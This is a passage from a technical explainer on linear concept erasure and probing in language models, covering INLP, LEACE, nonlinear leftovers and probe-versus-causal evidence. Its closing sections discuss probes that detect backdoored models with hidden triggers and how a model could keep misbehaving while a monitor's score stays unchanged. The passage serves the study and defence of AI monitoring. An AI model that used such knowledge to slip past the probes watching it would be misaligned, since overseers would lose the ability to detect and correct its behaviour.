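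Kumar and colleagues trained real classifiers only on examples with one value of the property, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. A sound eraser should leave such a classifier unchanged. On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation above zero. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the properties, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier came to depend on a property it had previously ignored.

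LEACE, a more precise eraser, has the same difficulty when the data are unbalanced, because a correlated feature has a different average in each class and LEACE must make those averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the activations' covariance with a task label the experimenter chooses. Balancing the data can also help. If the four kinds of example in the table were equally common, the averages for negation would be (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and deleting the direction in which they differ would leave the second coordinate intact. INLP with a maximum-margin probe would still choose $(1, 1)$, because the margin doesn't depend on how common each kind of example is.

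In a large model, a probe's direction can mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features while the model judged statements under an instruction to deceive. They ranked the features by their alignment with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 features. Deleting shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for deleting random ones. The shared features' advantage is partly a result of the method, because the second ranking selects features that affect the answer. The advantage was also smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

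### What linear erasure leaves behind

INLP and LEACE only prevent linear probes from recovering a property, but the rest of the network is nonlinear. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to erase gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. In the XOR activations, both classes have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing, and a later layer could still compute the label.

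Even a linear score can still distinguish two classes after erasure has made their averages equal. Suppose that 90% of one class scores −1 and the rest scores 9, while every member of the other class scores 0. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a threshold at −0.5 is 95% accurate when the classes are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise points out that equal averages do not force AUROC down to 0.5.

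Later layers can bring back what an experimenter erased. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with no input words masked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. If erasure causes no drop in performance, the network may not need the property, or it may have used a nonlinear copy that remained. Nonlinear erasers exist, but Jiang notes that blocking one kind of nonlinear probe has not reliably blocked others.

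### When a monitor needs causal evidence

A monitor that only raises alarms, such as the backdoor probes mentioned earlier, does not need these tests. Barez and colleagues describe one for models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. It uses the difference in mean activations between prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and the same prompts answered "no". It detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the contrasting prompts need not mention the trigger or the behaviour.

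Someone who plans to change a model's behaviour through a probe's direction needs to test it by intervening, because probe accuracy is a poor guide to the effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Probes on all the coordinates were at least 99.9% accurate in both models. Intervening on a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but intervening on one direction or several had no selective effect in BAGEL.

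Causal evidence also matters if the monitor has to keep working after further training, or against a model that learns to avoid it. Deleting only the direction the monitor reads is a suitable test for this purpose, even though it cannot show whether the model needs the property. If the misbehaviour continues after the deletion, the model can misbehave while the monitor's score stays constant. A new probe might still find the property in the altered activations, but the monitor in use would miss it.
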